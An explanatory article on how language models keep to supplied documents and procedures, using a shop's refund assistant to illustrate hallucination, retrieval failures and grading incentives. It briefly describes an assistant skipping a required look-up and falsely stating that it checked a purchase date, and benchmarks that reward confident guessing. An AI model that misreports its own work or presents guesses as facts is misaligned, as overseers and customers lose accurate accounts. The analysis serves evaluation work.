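# How language models keep to supplied documents and methods, and how to check that they do

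## What it means for an answer to be grounded or to follow a method

A language model's answer is grounded when the supplied material supports every factual claim in it. Method adherence is the degree to which the model carried out the steps of a supplied method and applied its definitions. An answer can have either property without the other. Supplied material can be anything a user or organisation provides for the task, such as a contract, a staff handbook or a checklist. A bank whose model answers questions from its terms and conditions mostly needs grounding, while a clinic whose model works through a triage form needs method adherence as well.

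### The model and its context

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which can be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's help page *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of completing the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned". Early in training, the model completes it more or less at random. Training on millions of sentences then adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until "right", "around" and "back" become likely continuations. The model picks among plausible continuations partly by chance, so the same question can produce different answers. According to OpenAI, the weights hold patterns and no copies of the training text. Remembered knowledge, which researchers usually call parametric knowledge, is what a model can state from its weights alone.

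A model also draws on its context, the material available to it while it writes. According to *Context windows*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, the context holds the system prompt (instructions a builder writes ahead of the conversation), every message so far, any documents and images, and the definitions and results of tools. A tool is ordinary software the model can call, such as a search of an order database. The reply joins the context as the model writes it. On recent Claude models, the context can hold up to a million tokens.

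A finished sentence doesn't show where its content came from. A time limit copied from a supplied handbook looks the same as one the model partly recalls from many other companies' websites in its training data.

### Four ways to customise a model

The simplest way is to write standing instructions for what the model should do and avoid. The product places these in the context of every conversation.

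OpenAI's custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that customers configure for one purpose. A customer can attach up to 20 files of up to 512 MB each. That can be far more text than fits in the model's context, so the product needs retrieval, which means searching the files for passages and adding them to the model's input before it answers. OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs* advises customers to use files for reference material and to put rules and workflow in the instructions. This makes sense because the instructions are always in the context, while a rule in a file is there only if a search retrieves it.

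A skill is a reusable instruction file for one kind of task, sometimes with scripts and templates attached. Anthropic's *Agent Skills* describes loading in stages. At the start, the context holds only the skill's name and description, about 100 tokens. When a request matches the description, the model opens the main instructions, which are normally under 5,000 tokens. It reads further files only if the task needs them, and when it runs a script, only the script's output enters the context. A model can therefore also fail to follow a skill's procedure because it never opened the file containing the steps.

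Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on chosen examples or rewards, which changes its weights. OpenAI's *Model optimization* recommends it for uses such as consistent formatting and correcting failures to follow instructions. In May 2026, OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had not used it before, and existing customers will be unable to start new training jobs from 6 January 2027.

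OpenAI is phasing out custom GPTs too. Its *GPTs in ChatGPT* gives 11 December 2026 as the standard retirement date for affected Enterprise workspaces. Plugins are replacing them, and OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* says these can package skills together with connections to outside services. The product names will probably keep changing, but a builder still has to decide what to put in the instructions, what in a reference file and what in a skill.

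### The refund desk

Suppose a shop runs a chat assistant for customers who want their money back. The builder connects it to the order database and gives it this procedure:

1. Get the order number.
2. Look up the purchase date.
3. Refuse if more than 14 days have passed since the purchase.
4. Check for earlier refunds.
5. Approve a refund of up to £50, or pass a larger one to a manager.

A shop allows 14 days for returns. A customer asks how long she has to return a kettle, and the assistant replies that she has 30 days. The reply sounds right because many shops allow 30 days.

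Another customer writes that he bought a toaster "about a month ago" and wants his £35 back. The assistant refuses, citing the 14-day limit. It states the rule correctly, and the refusal is right because the database shows he bought the toaster 33 days ago, but the assistant never looked up the date. This is an ungrounded success, a correct final answer reached without carrying out the prescribed steps. The term is a little awkward, because every sentence in the reply may have support even though the assistant skipped a step. The shop should still care, because if another customer says "about a month" about a toaster bought 12 days ago, the same shortcut will lead the assistant to refuse a valid claim.

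### Supported and true

The 30-day reply is unsupported content, which means a statement in the output that the supplied material does not back. Truth is deliberately not part of this definition. A statement can be supported, true, both or neither, and all four cases can occur at the refund desk.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **The procedure supports it** | "You can ask for a refund within 14 days." | "I can approve refunds of up to £50." Head office cut the limit to £40 last week and nobody updated the procedure. |
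| **The procedure does not support it** | "A card refund usually takes a few days to reach your account." The procedure has nothing on payment times. | "You have 30 days to ask for a refund." |

The £50 reply is the shop's fault. The model used the text it had correctly, so better grounding would not have helped. The remark about card payments is harder to judge because it is probably harmless, but nobody at the shop has checked or approved it.

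When a customer asks something the procedure does not cover, such as whether she can exchange the kettle for a blue one, the grounded response is to abstain, which means saying that the supplied material does not answer the question.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, put the difference between support and truth into symbols. Take an answer *a*, break it into its separate claims, and call the reference text *R*. Read $R \models c$ as "R gives sufficient evidence for claim c", and $R \models \neg c$ as "R contradicts c". A test of support fails the answer if

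$$\exists c \in \text{claims}(a): R \not\models c,$$

that is, if any claim lacks evidence in the reference. A test of factual correctness fails it if

$$\exists c \in \text{claims}(a): R \models \neg c \ \text{ or } \ (c \text{ is specific and untrue}).$$

A statement can lack support in the supplied document without contradicting it. A true detail that the document doesn't include, such as the card-payment remark, therefore fails the support test but passes the factual one.

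Testing for support rather than factual correctness changes results in practice. Valjakka and colleagues collected answers to 300 general-knowledge questions from three models and had people label the 900 answers for factual correctness. They then used seven language models as judges to label the same answers. When prompted to check whether the short reference answer supported each answer, the judges tended to reject answers that people had labeled correct. Most judges came closer to the human labels when prompted to check factual correctness. Valjakka and colleagues note that support is often the right target where documents are meant to be the standard. Support seems the better default for the refund desk, since a shop can vouch only for what it wrote.

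The study is less useful for the out-of-date £50 limit. Its human labellers started from the reference answer and could consult outside sources only when the comparison didn't settle a claim, so they could easily miss an error in the reference. Checking answers against any document has the same weakness.

### What researchers mean by "hallucination"

Most research on unsupported content calls it "hallucination", a term whose meaning has changed over time. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the term to machine translation, where it referred to output unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers also judged output against its source, and counted anything in a summary that the article did not support as a hallucination, even if it was true. They later distinguished intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic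 ones, which a reader cannot verify from it. As models grew more capable, many authors began to use the term for any fluent but false statement about the world.

Recent papers often add an adjective to "hallucination". *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses "faithfulness hallucination" for output that contradicts, ignores or invents material relative to the context, and "factuality hallucination" for output that departs from real-world facts. Usage still varies, and *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, counts misreading the question as a faithfulness hallucination, although that has nothing to do with documents. Readers can therefore learn little from a published "hallucination rate" unless they know what the output was compared with.

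Liu and colleagues propose that every such test should declare the reference that fixes what counts as true, the part of it that the model could see, and a conflict policy for when sources disagree. In their example, a passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, but a model asked where Holmes lives replies that he is fictional and has no real address. That reply is wrong if the reference is the passage and right if it is the real world. A shop that deploys a refund assistant has a conflict policy, even if unwritten, that its own rule overrides whatever the model has learned about other shops.

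Their definition is narrower than the support test. A claim can be true, false or unknown against the reference, and only a false claim makes the output a hallucination. If the refund procedure is the only reference, the 30-day reply is false and the card-payment remark is unknown. Someone auditing the shop's assistant would want to flag both.

Benchmark scores suggest that keeping to a document and knowing facts about the world are separate abilities. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on long answers that had to stay within a supplied document, and on factual questions answered from memory. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% on the memory questions, 13 points above its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the document test it scored 69.0%, against 74.2% for the older model, a gap wider than the margins of error. Both models are now about a year old or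 more, but the results are a reason not to assume that a more knowledgeable model will also keep more closely to a supplied document.

### Grounding and adherence come apart

Whether an answer is grounded depends on its text and the supplied material, so a reader with both can check it sentence by sentence. A verifier, which is a program or model that decides whether a passage supports a claim, can automate the check. Adherence to a method depends on what the model did before it answered. For example, the refund assistant can produce the same message in two runs even if it looked up the database in only one of them.

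The toaster refusal cited only a supported rule but skipped the method. An assistant can also follow the method and still make an unsupported claim. Suppose it gets the order number, finds a purchase nine days old, applies the 14-day limit, checks for earlier refunds and approves £35, all in the correct order, but then wrongly tells the customer that refunds are open for 30 days. If it had applied the 30-day figure at step 3 to a purchase 20 days old, it would have broken the method too, because it would have approved a refund it should have refused.

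An assistant can also depart from a method by performing a step incorrectly. One that counts the 14 days from delivery has performed step 3, but with the wrong definition of when the period starts.

Liu and colleagues make a similar distinction for agents, which are models that act through tools over several turns. They call an agent's wrong belief about its surroundings a hallucination. When the agent's beliefs are right, they call picking the wrong action a planning error and ignoring the goal an instruction-following error. Method adherence covers much of the last two categories. The distinction is less clear when a model reports on its own work. An assistant that writes "I have checked your purchase date" without checking has skipped a step and also made a false statement about what it did.

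### What a user, a builder and an auditor can see

How much of this anyone can detect depends on access.

| Person | What they see | The 30-day reply | The missing look-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat user | The answer only | Detectable only with the shop's policy from elsewhere | Not visible |
| Builder | Also the files and instructions | Visible on comparing the answer with the procedure | Not visible from the answer |
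| Auditor | Also the traces | Visible | Visible if the log is complete |

A trace is a log of what a model did, including its tool calls, their inputs and their results. In the toaster example, the trace would show no query to the order database before the refusal.

The builder's position is weaker than the table suggests, because a builder who has the instructions may not see the answers users receive. OpenAI, for example, does not let builders of custom GPTs view users' individual conversations with them. A builder can still run test conversations to do an altered-document test, which means changing or removing supplied material to see whether the output changes as it should. If the builder changes 14 days to 10 in the procedure and the assistant still says 30, that number is not coming from the procedure.

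Here, an auditor is anyone with access to the records, often an administrator at the organisation. According to OpenAI's *Skills in ChatGPT*, eligible Enterprise and Edu administrators can review supported skill events and the related conversation records. If the refund desk's records include the messages and leave out the database queries, an auditor can catch the 30-day reply but can't tell whether the assistant looked up the toaster.

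## Why a model adds what its documents do not say

The refund assistant's reply that customers have 30 days has two possible causes. The 14-day rule may be missing from the model's context, so the model fills the gap with a typical figure. Or the rule may be there, but what the model learned about other shops outweighs it. Researchers mostly study the two separately, as guessing and as conflict between document and memory. Gaps seem to be the bigger problem for current models. Most of them follow a document that contradicts their training data, but in one test a commercial product answered nearly every question that its documents did not cover.

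### Predicting the next token

Suppose the assistant has written "You have" and the next token should be a number. The model gives every possible next token a probability. With the procedure in the context, "14" might get 90% and "30" 10%, and then about one reply in ten will say 30 days. The probabilities don't show which number came from the shop's procedure and which from training, and the procedure can affect the reply only by changing them.

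OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that pretraining (the first stage of training, on huge amounts of text) shows the model fluent language without labelling any statement true or false. A model can learn spelling from examples alone because spelling follows consistent patterns, but arbitrary facts have no such patterns. OpenAI compares predicting these facts to predicting a pet's birthday from its photograph, which any program would keep getting wrong, however advanced.

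The research paper behind that post makes the argument precise. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, start from an easier job than writing, which is sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Half of the statements come from the training text and half are random errors. Any language model can serve as the sorter if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $E$ is the set of possible errors. They then prove that

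$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta .$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of errors in what the model writes, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ (for "is it valid") is the share of statements the sorter gets wrong, and $V$ is the set of valid statements. The last term, $\delta$, measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the training text at that threshold, and ordinary pretraining pushes it towards zero. For birthdays that never appeared in training, the sorter can do little better than chance, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is near one half. Each person has 364 wrong dates, so $|V|/|E|$ is tiny. The lower limit on the error rate for these questions is therefore close to 1.

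Models are also prone to errors about facts that appear only once in training. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. Models rarely get national capitals wrong, because the training text repeats them many times.

A shop's returns period is an arbitrary fact too. A model can't work out this shop's 14 days from other text, where the closest thing to a pattern is what other shops do. But the theorem covers only models fresh from pretraining, and it concerns facts learned from training text, not documents placed in the context. Kalai and colleagues also argue that such errors are avoidable in a finished product, since a system could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and say "I don't know" to everything else. This raises the question of why later training hasn't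 taught models to say "I don't know" more often.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade models. Most benchmarks award 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Take a model with a 20% chance of being right. A guess is worth

$$0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0 = 0.2$$

points on average, and a blank is worth nothing. Even a random guess at a birthday, with 1 chance in 365, beats a blank. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and one gave partial credit.

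Now suppose a wrong answer costs $L$ points. A guess with probability $p$ of being right is worth $p - L(1-p)$, which is positive only when

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

A guess with a 20% chance of being right has an expected score of $0.2 - 0.8L$, where $L$ is the penalty for a wrong answer, so leaving the answer blank is better whenever the penalty is above a quarter of a point. With a penalty of 1 point, guessing is better only above 50% confidence. Raising that threshold to 75% requires a penalty of 3 points (the 2025 paper mistakenly prints 2), and raising it to 90% requires 9.

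A score that counts only correct answers can hide a large difference in error rates. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 24% correctly, got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini, also from OpenAI, answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. Counting only correct answers puts o4-mini ahead, but deducting just a twentieth of a point for each error would reverse the order.

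Benchmark scores influence how models answer because developers use them to choose training data, model designs and the versions they release. Human ratings may also encourage models to add what their documents do not say. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people who rate answers for training often prefer confident, fluent replies to hedged ones, and the automatic scoring models built from their ratings reproduce that preference.

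Even with retrieval, a model graded on correct answers alone still gains by guessing whenever the search finds nothing useful. Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, tested what commercial products do in that position. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means answering with the help of retrieval.) They collected one web document for each of 1,000 factual questions and loaded the same collection into three products. They found that 18 of the documents didn't contain the answer. A product that kept to its documents would have abstained on those 18 questions. Over three runs, CustomGPT.ai's product answered them 17% of the time, OpenAI's 22% and Google's 98%.

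The three products correctly answered 97% to 98% of the questions they attempted, so a buyer who looked only at that figure would have seen little difference between them. Google's product even had the highest overall accuracy. It gave 53 answers to questions its documents couldn't settle, and 33 of them were true, presumably because the model drew on remembered knowledge. A model has no memory of a shop's unpublished internal rules, which is why Do Rosario and colleagues expect more invention on private documents, though they didn't test any.

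Eighteen questions is a small number, and all three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai. Their company's lead over OpenAI is one question, which could easily be chance. The gap between Google's product and the other two is far too large to be chance. The instructions are also unlikely to explain it, because Google's product had an explicit instruction to decline when the documents lacked the answer and CustomGPT.ai's had none. Product design may explain part of the gap, since a product that declines when its search finds nothing will guess less, whatever model it runs. CustomGPT.ai's product abstained 289 times on questions that its documents did answer, and in 258 of those cases its search had returned no citations.

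### Does stating the penalty help?

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, so that the model can guess when guessing is harmless and abstain when errors are heavily penalized. A later version of their work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, April 2026), tested this on four leading models of late 2025, using 4,326 SimpleQA questions. It also tested a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent.

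The safeguard cut errors in all four models but also cut correct answers. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, which would count as a decline on an ordinary leaderboard. With 1 point off for each error, its score rose from 0.43 to 0.52. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty tried. This included a penalty of zero, where the prompt told the model never to abstain and the safeguard picked the better of the model's two answers.

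The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by saying "I don't know" to every question.

Smaller models seem to respond to the wording and hardly at all to the stakes. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion weights. At a stated threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, moving the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, although a higher threshold should raise it. Moon also told the models how likely their answer was to be correct and asked whether to give it. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means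 ignoring it, their decisions averaged 0.037.

An abstention rate of 91% isn't a success either. When Moon made the same models answer every question, they got between 35% and 61% of them right, so most of the models were withholding many correct answers when they abstained. A builder who adds "say so if you don't know" and sees more abstentions can't conclude that the assistant is declining the right questions.

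Some evaluators have already changed how they score models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), at the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, built AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 questions scored from −100 to 100, with deductions for wrong answers. This scoring at least stops rewarding developers for models that present guesses as facts. However, AA-Omniscience measures recall from memory, not whether a model abstains when its documents don't contain the answer.

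### When the document and the model's memory disagree

Sometimes the document contains the answer, so the model has no need to abstain, but its training points to a different one. Studies of such conflicts have reached very different results. In 2021 Longpre and colleagues replaced names in passages with wrong ones and found that models kept to their remembered answer about 47% of the time. In 2024 Xie and colleagues gave models fluent passages arguing for a false answer, and the models adopted it about 96% of the time.

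Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that researchers have been conflating three situations, or "regimes". In the first, the model sees a single document and nothing else prompts it to recall its own answer. In the second, its remembered answer is already in the conversation when it receives a document that contradicts it. In the third, the task states which source the model should follow.

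The experiments, from May 2026, used 450 questions about facts such as who directed a film. Jeripity Venkata sorted them into three equal groups by the number of Wikipedia page views for the subject, as a rough measure of how often a model would have met the fact in training. Each "document" was one confident false sentence, for instance naming the wrong director. Five models answered under several conditions:

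- with the question alone, which gave the model's own answer;
- with the false sentence placed before the question;
- with a reminder of the model's own answer in the same message as the false sentence;
- in a two-turn conversation, with the model's own answer in the first turn and the false sentence in the second.

This took 8,970 calls to the models. Another 1,000 calls tested 100 of the questions with an instruction to use only the document or only the model's own knowledge. The percentages below show how often the answer followed the false sentence.

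| Model | False sentence alone | After own answer, little-known facts | After own answer, well-known facts | With an instruction to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

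Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed a single false sentence 99.1% of the time. In the two-turn condition, where it had already given its own answer, the rate fell to 85.1% across all questions, mostly because of questions about well-known facts. GPT-5.5 behaved almost identically. DeepSeek's figures were low partly because it hedged, with about a quarter of its two-turn replies backing neither answer.

The instruction had the largest effect. When told to use only the document, all five models followed the false sentence in essentially every case. When they were told to use their own knowledge, with the false sentence still visible, the rate fell to between 6% and 71%. Gemini had barely resisted in the two-turn test but resisted well under this second instruction, so its earlier deference looks more like default behavior than an inability to reject the false sentence.

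Putting the model's earlier answer into the same message ("You said...") had little effect on GPT-5.5, which still followed the false sentence 98.2% of the time, compared with 84.0% in the two-turn version. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to the structure of the conversation. But the second turn also opened with the words "New source disagrees", which the single-message version lacked, and that warning may explain some of the difference.

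On this account, the 47% and 96% findings both belong to the first regime and differ in the quality of the evidence. Swapping one name in a passage leaves other details that still fit the original person, so the passage is no longer coherent. A passage written from scratch around the false answer has no such details. This explanation is plausible, but Jeripity Venkata infers it from the older studies and never varied the coherence of a passage. The older studies also used different models, three years apart, which could account for some of the gap.

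Some independent evidence supports the idea. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 open models prompts that made a false statement, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked about it. When they replaced the bare sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens, the false answer became more probable in all 31 models, typically by 19 percentage points.

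The other results do not support simple rules. Larger models tended to favour remembered answers more, but the strength of this tendency varied considerably between model families. Of the 31 models, 17 were less likely to accept false capitals for frequently mentioned countries, but the largest model, Qwen3-32B, showed no such pattern. Training after pretraining made the Qwen3 family favour the document more and the instruction-tuned Ministral-3 models favour remembered answers more. Changing only the phrasing could alter how often a model gave the remembered answer by up to 95 percentage points. The largest change occurred in Qwen3-14B, when a question was replaced with an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of...".

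Nearly all of this evidence comes from short factual questions and deliberately false statements. Jeripity Venkata, working alone, tested mostly facts about films, books and other creative works. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) gives reasons to think the problem is milder when a user supplies a real handbook. Her group compared artificial test sets with documents retrieved for real claims. Direct conflicts were rare in the real documents, and models resisted them less than the artificial tests would suggest.

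Augenstein's group also found that facts that change over time or depend on viewpoint were harder to override with a document than facts that never change, though one might expect the opposite. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect, using the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry as a measure of change, but a work's director or author rarely changes, and people edit those entries for many reasons. Returns periods differ between shops and change over the years, so Augenstein's less reassuring result may be the more relevant one for the refund desk.

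### Inside the network

Most language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers, each containing attention heads and a feed-forward part. An attention head carries information from earlier tokens to the position where the model is about to write, so the "14" in the procedure can reach the reply only through attention. The feed-forward part works on one position at a time, using its own weights and whatever attention has brought there. Many researchers have treated the feed-forward part as the main store of remembered facts.

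Sun and colleagues (2025), whose work Jeripity Venkata summarises, traced unsupported content to two faults. Certain attention heads, which they call copying heads, can fail to retain the supplied passage while the model writes. Certain feed-forward parts can also add so much remembered material that it overwrites the passage. At the refund desk, the first fault would make "14" less probable than it should be, and the second would make "30" more probable.

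Turning up a head that favours the document is not a reliable way to keep a model to it, because the head's role can change. Jin and colleagues (2024) identified some heads that mostly draw on the context and others that mostly draw on memory. But Fouilhé and colleagues report a 2025 study by Li and colleagues in which heads switched from one role to the other after a slight change in the degree of conflict. A head that keeps the assistant on the 14-day rule for one question could therefore push it towards 30 days for another. The effects of adjusting several heads also didn't necessarily add up.

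It is also hard to locate where a model stores knowledge. Augenstein describes experiments in which her group removed most of the feed-forward neurons they were studying without much change in the model's predictions. They suspect that attention weights also store a good deal of knowledge. If so, the account in which attention copies information and feed-forward layers store knowledge is a useful first approximation, but too simple to describe the model's actual structure.

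To see when the choice between the two answers becomes visible, Fouilhé and colleagues converted the network's intermediate state at each layer into token probabilities, as if the model had to answer at that point. In every model family they tested, the remembered answer and the document's answer separated clearly only in the second half of the network. This narrows down where to look but doesn't identify which components determine the answer. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which a builder who rents a commercial model doesn't have.

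### The 14-day rule

If the assistant has the procedure in its context and is asked a plain question about returning a kettle, it will very probably say 14 days. A one-line rule resembles the single false sentences that Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 99.1% of the time, and a shop's own policy is more believable than most of those. Nobody has tested whether that rate carries over, but if it did, about nine in 1,000 replies to such questions would depart from the rule.

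An earlier mistake raises the risk. Suppose the assistant's first reply says customers have 30 days to return an item, before any search has retrieved the returns policy. When the policy enters the context with the customer's next message, the context already contains the assistant's contradictory answer, which resembles the two-turn test. Keeping the rule in the standing instructions avoids this. Fine-tuning on the rule is less straightforward because training a model on new facts can eventually make it invent more.

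Customers also vary in how they phrase a question. One who asks "How long do I have under your policy?" directs the model to the procedure, while one who asks "Shops normally give you 30 days, don't they?" introduces the competing figure and makes it natural for the model to agree. None of these studies tested leading questions from customers, but phrasing changed the results with capital cities so much that a builder would be wise to test both versions.

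Most of the assistant's unsupported replies will probably come from questions the procedure does not answer. For example, a customer might ask whether she can return a used kettle. "Items must be unused and in their original packaging" is a very likely continuation because many shops have that rule. The procedure contains no rule on used goods, so the copying heads have no competing answer to copy. The same thing happens when the shop has a written rule but the file containing it never reaches the model.

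## How uploaded files reach the model, and where they get lost

After the owner of the refund desk uploads a 60-page staff handbook, the file's name appears on the screen, but the handbook's rule on used goods may still be missing from the model's context when a customer asks about her kettle. Software first converts the file to text, splits the text into passages and indexes them. When the question arrives, the software searches the index, ranks the results and copies the highest-ranked passages into the model's input. Text can be lost at any of these steps, and the model then answers from whatever is left.

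### Turning the file into text

A PDF records where each character sits on the page, and a scanned page is a picture. Extraction software has to rebuild the sentences and tables, and tables come out worst. A table allowing 14 days for electrical goods and 28 for clothing can become a string of words and numbers that doesn't show which number belongs to which product. The model may then pair them wrongly.

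The result also depends on the file type and where the user puts the file. According to OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise*, the version of ChatGPT sold to large organisations extracts the text of Word files and presentations and ignores any images inside them. It normally uses a Python program to read spreadsheets, even if they contain mostly prose. It reads both the text and the pictures in a PDF attached to a message, but only the text of a PDF stored in a project or among a custom GPT's files. A builder could therefore attach a PDF of the returns flowchart to a chat, find that the model can read it, and then lose the flowchart by adding the same PDF to the assistant's files.

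OpenAI's *Troubleshooting GPTs* recommends converting complicated layouts to plain text and describing important images in words. A builder can check whether a table's contents reached the model by asking the assistant for a number that appears only in that table.

### Cutting the text into passages

Most search systems split documents into passages of a few paragraphs, because a whole handbook covers too many subjects to match any one question closely. Suppose the handbook gives the 14-day rule in one paragraph and begins the next with "This does not apply to clearance items." If the split falls between them, the first passage reads like a complete rule. The second doesn't show what "this" refers to, so a search about refunding a kettle may well miss the exception. Overlapping the passages and repeating the section heading at the top of each one both help.

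Technical manuals have the same problem with the names of machines. *SOPRAG* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of search over industrial procedures, points out that cutting can separate a step from the context that governs it, such as the equipment it applies to. A technician could then receive a genuine step from the manual and carry it out on the wrong pump.

### Matching the question to a passage

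The index usually holds a vector for each passage. A vector is a long list of numbers, and a model trained for the purpose gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. The software converts the search phrase into a vector $q$ in the same way and compares it with each passage's vector $p$, most often by cosine similarity:

$$\text{sim}(q,p)=\frac{q\cdot p}{\|q\|\,\|p\|}=\frac{\sum_i q_i p_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2}}$$

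The score depends only on the directions of the two vectors. For example, (3, 4) and (6, 8) point the same way and score 1, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) are at right angles and score 0. In practice, the vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers.

Vector search can match a customer's request for her "money back" to a handbook that only uses the word "reimbursement". It is weaker on exact identifiers, and may treat kettle KT-204 and kettle KT-240 as nearly the same. It also measures how close a passage is to the question in subject, not whether it answers the question, so "Customers can return kettles" and "Customers cannot return kettles" have very similar vectors.

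Keyword ranking avoids some of these weaknesses. The standard method, BM25, scores a passage by the exact words it shares with the search phrase. A rare word such as "KT-204" counts for more than a common one such as "return". Each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and a long passage scores lower than a short one with the same matches. But BM25 gives no credit for "reimbursement" when the search phrase is "money back".

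ChatGPT Enterprise combines both methods. The model writes a search phrase based on the user's message, and this step can also go wrong. For example, a customer might ask in one message about a broken kettle, the return postage and the voucher she paid with. According to OpenAI, its GPT-series models make only one search per message, which would have to cover all three subjects, while its o-series reasoning models typically make two or three and can adjust each search based on what the last one found. OpenAI advises users to ask about separate subjects one at a time.

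The software then keeps only the top-ranked passages. If it keeps five, the passage ranked sixth has no effect on the reply, even though the shop uploaded it.

### What ChatGPT Enterprise pastes in

Some products skip the search for part of a file. ChatGPT Enterprise puts up to 110,000 tokens of uploaded text, or about 170 pages of plain text, directly into the context. If a single document is longer than that, the model gets the first 110,000 tokens and has to search for the rest. A rule on page 300 therefore reaches the model only if a search finds it. A builder who tests the assistant with questions about the opening chapters will overestimate how well it handles the whole document.

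When several documents together exceed the limit, the product divides the first 55,000 tokens evenly among them. It shares out the other 55,000 in proportion to how much of each document remains. Suppose the shop uploads a returns manual of 50,000 tokens and a product catalogue of 150,000. Each gets 27,500 tokens in the first round, which leaves 22,500 tokens of the manual and 122,500 of the catalogue. In the second round the manual gets

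$$55{,}000 \times \frac{22{,}500}{22{,}500 + 122{,}500} \approx 8{,}500$$

more tokens, for a total of about 36,000. On its own, the manual would have fitted in full. Adding the catalogue pushes 14,000 tokens of it out of the context and leaves them to the search.

The exact limits may already be out of date, since OpenAI warns that these details may change and its page still describes the o-series, an older line of models. Its advice to upload fewer, more focused documents should hold for any product that divides a fixed amount of space among uploaded files, because more of each file fits when the files are fewer and shorter.

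### When an answer needs two passages

A customer wants to return a kettle she bought in a clearance sale. The assistant needs both the 14-day rule and the exception. Suppose the search finds each passage 90% of the time, and that when the model has both it uses them faithfully 95% of the time. If the two searches succeed or fail independently, the share of right answers is

$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.95 \approx 0.77.$$

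Only about 77% of customers with this question get a properly supported answer, although each part of the system looks quite good on its own. A model that used its passages perfectly would raise that share only to 81%. Keeping the same model but finding each passage 99% of the time would raise it to 93%. A builder in this position should work on the search before paying for a better model.

Assuming that the system misses each passage independently has only a modest effect on the result. If the same search phrase tends to find both passages or neither, the system has both up to 90% of the time, and the share of right answers can rise to about 86%. If the system never misses both at once, the share falls to 76%. The calculation also ignores right answers reached by luck. For example, the assistant might refuse the clearance kettle for some unrelated reason.

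*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025) gave an early measurement of how such errors add up in the legal research assistants that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters were selling to lawyers in 2024. These tools searched legal databases before answering and made fewer errors than GPT-4, a general-purpose model, but they still gave false or wrongly sourced information in 17% to 33% of cases.

Those products are now two years old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. The commercial products that Do Rosario and colleagues tested in 2026 correctly answered 97% to 98% of the questions they attempted. But these were short factual questions, and the researchers had collected a document for each. A legal answer often depends on several documents, and on whether a ruling still stands or applies in the client's jurisdiction, which a similarity search can't determine. The refund desk would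 have the same trouble if last year's returns policy were still in the folder, because the old policy would match a customer's question as well as the current one.

### Finding a whole procedure

A procedure is harder to retrieve than a fact because the model needs all of it, in order. Suppose the software cuts the five-step refund procedure into separate steps, and a customer asks for £35 back. The search might return only step 1, about the order number, and step 5, about approving refunds of up to £50. Together they look like a complete procedure, so the assistant approves the refund without checking the date or looking for earlier refunds.

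Lin and colleagues measured how often a search finds the right procedure. They collected 800 documents from four fields and had a language model write 1,000 questions an operator might ask. They compared keyword search, vector search and their own system, SOPRAG.

| Field | Documents | Keyword search: right one first | Vector search: right one first | SOPRAG: right one first | SOPRAG: right one in top five |
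|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | 414 | 28% | 30% | 40% | 64% |
| Liquid cooling | 53 | 45% | 38% | 46% | 78% |
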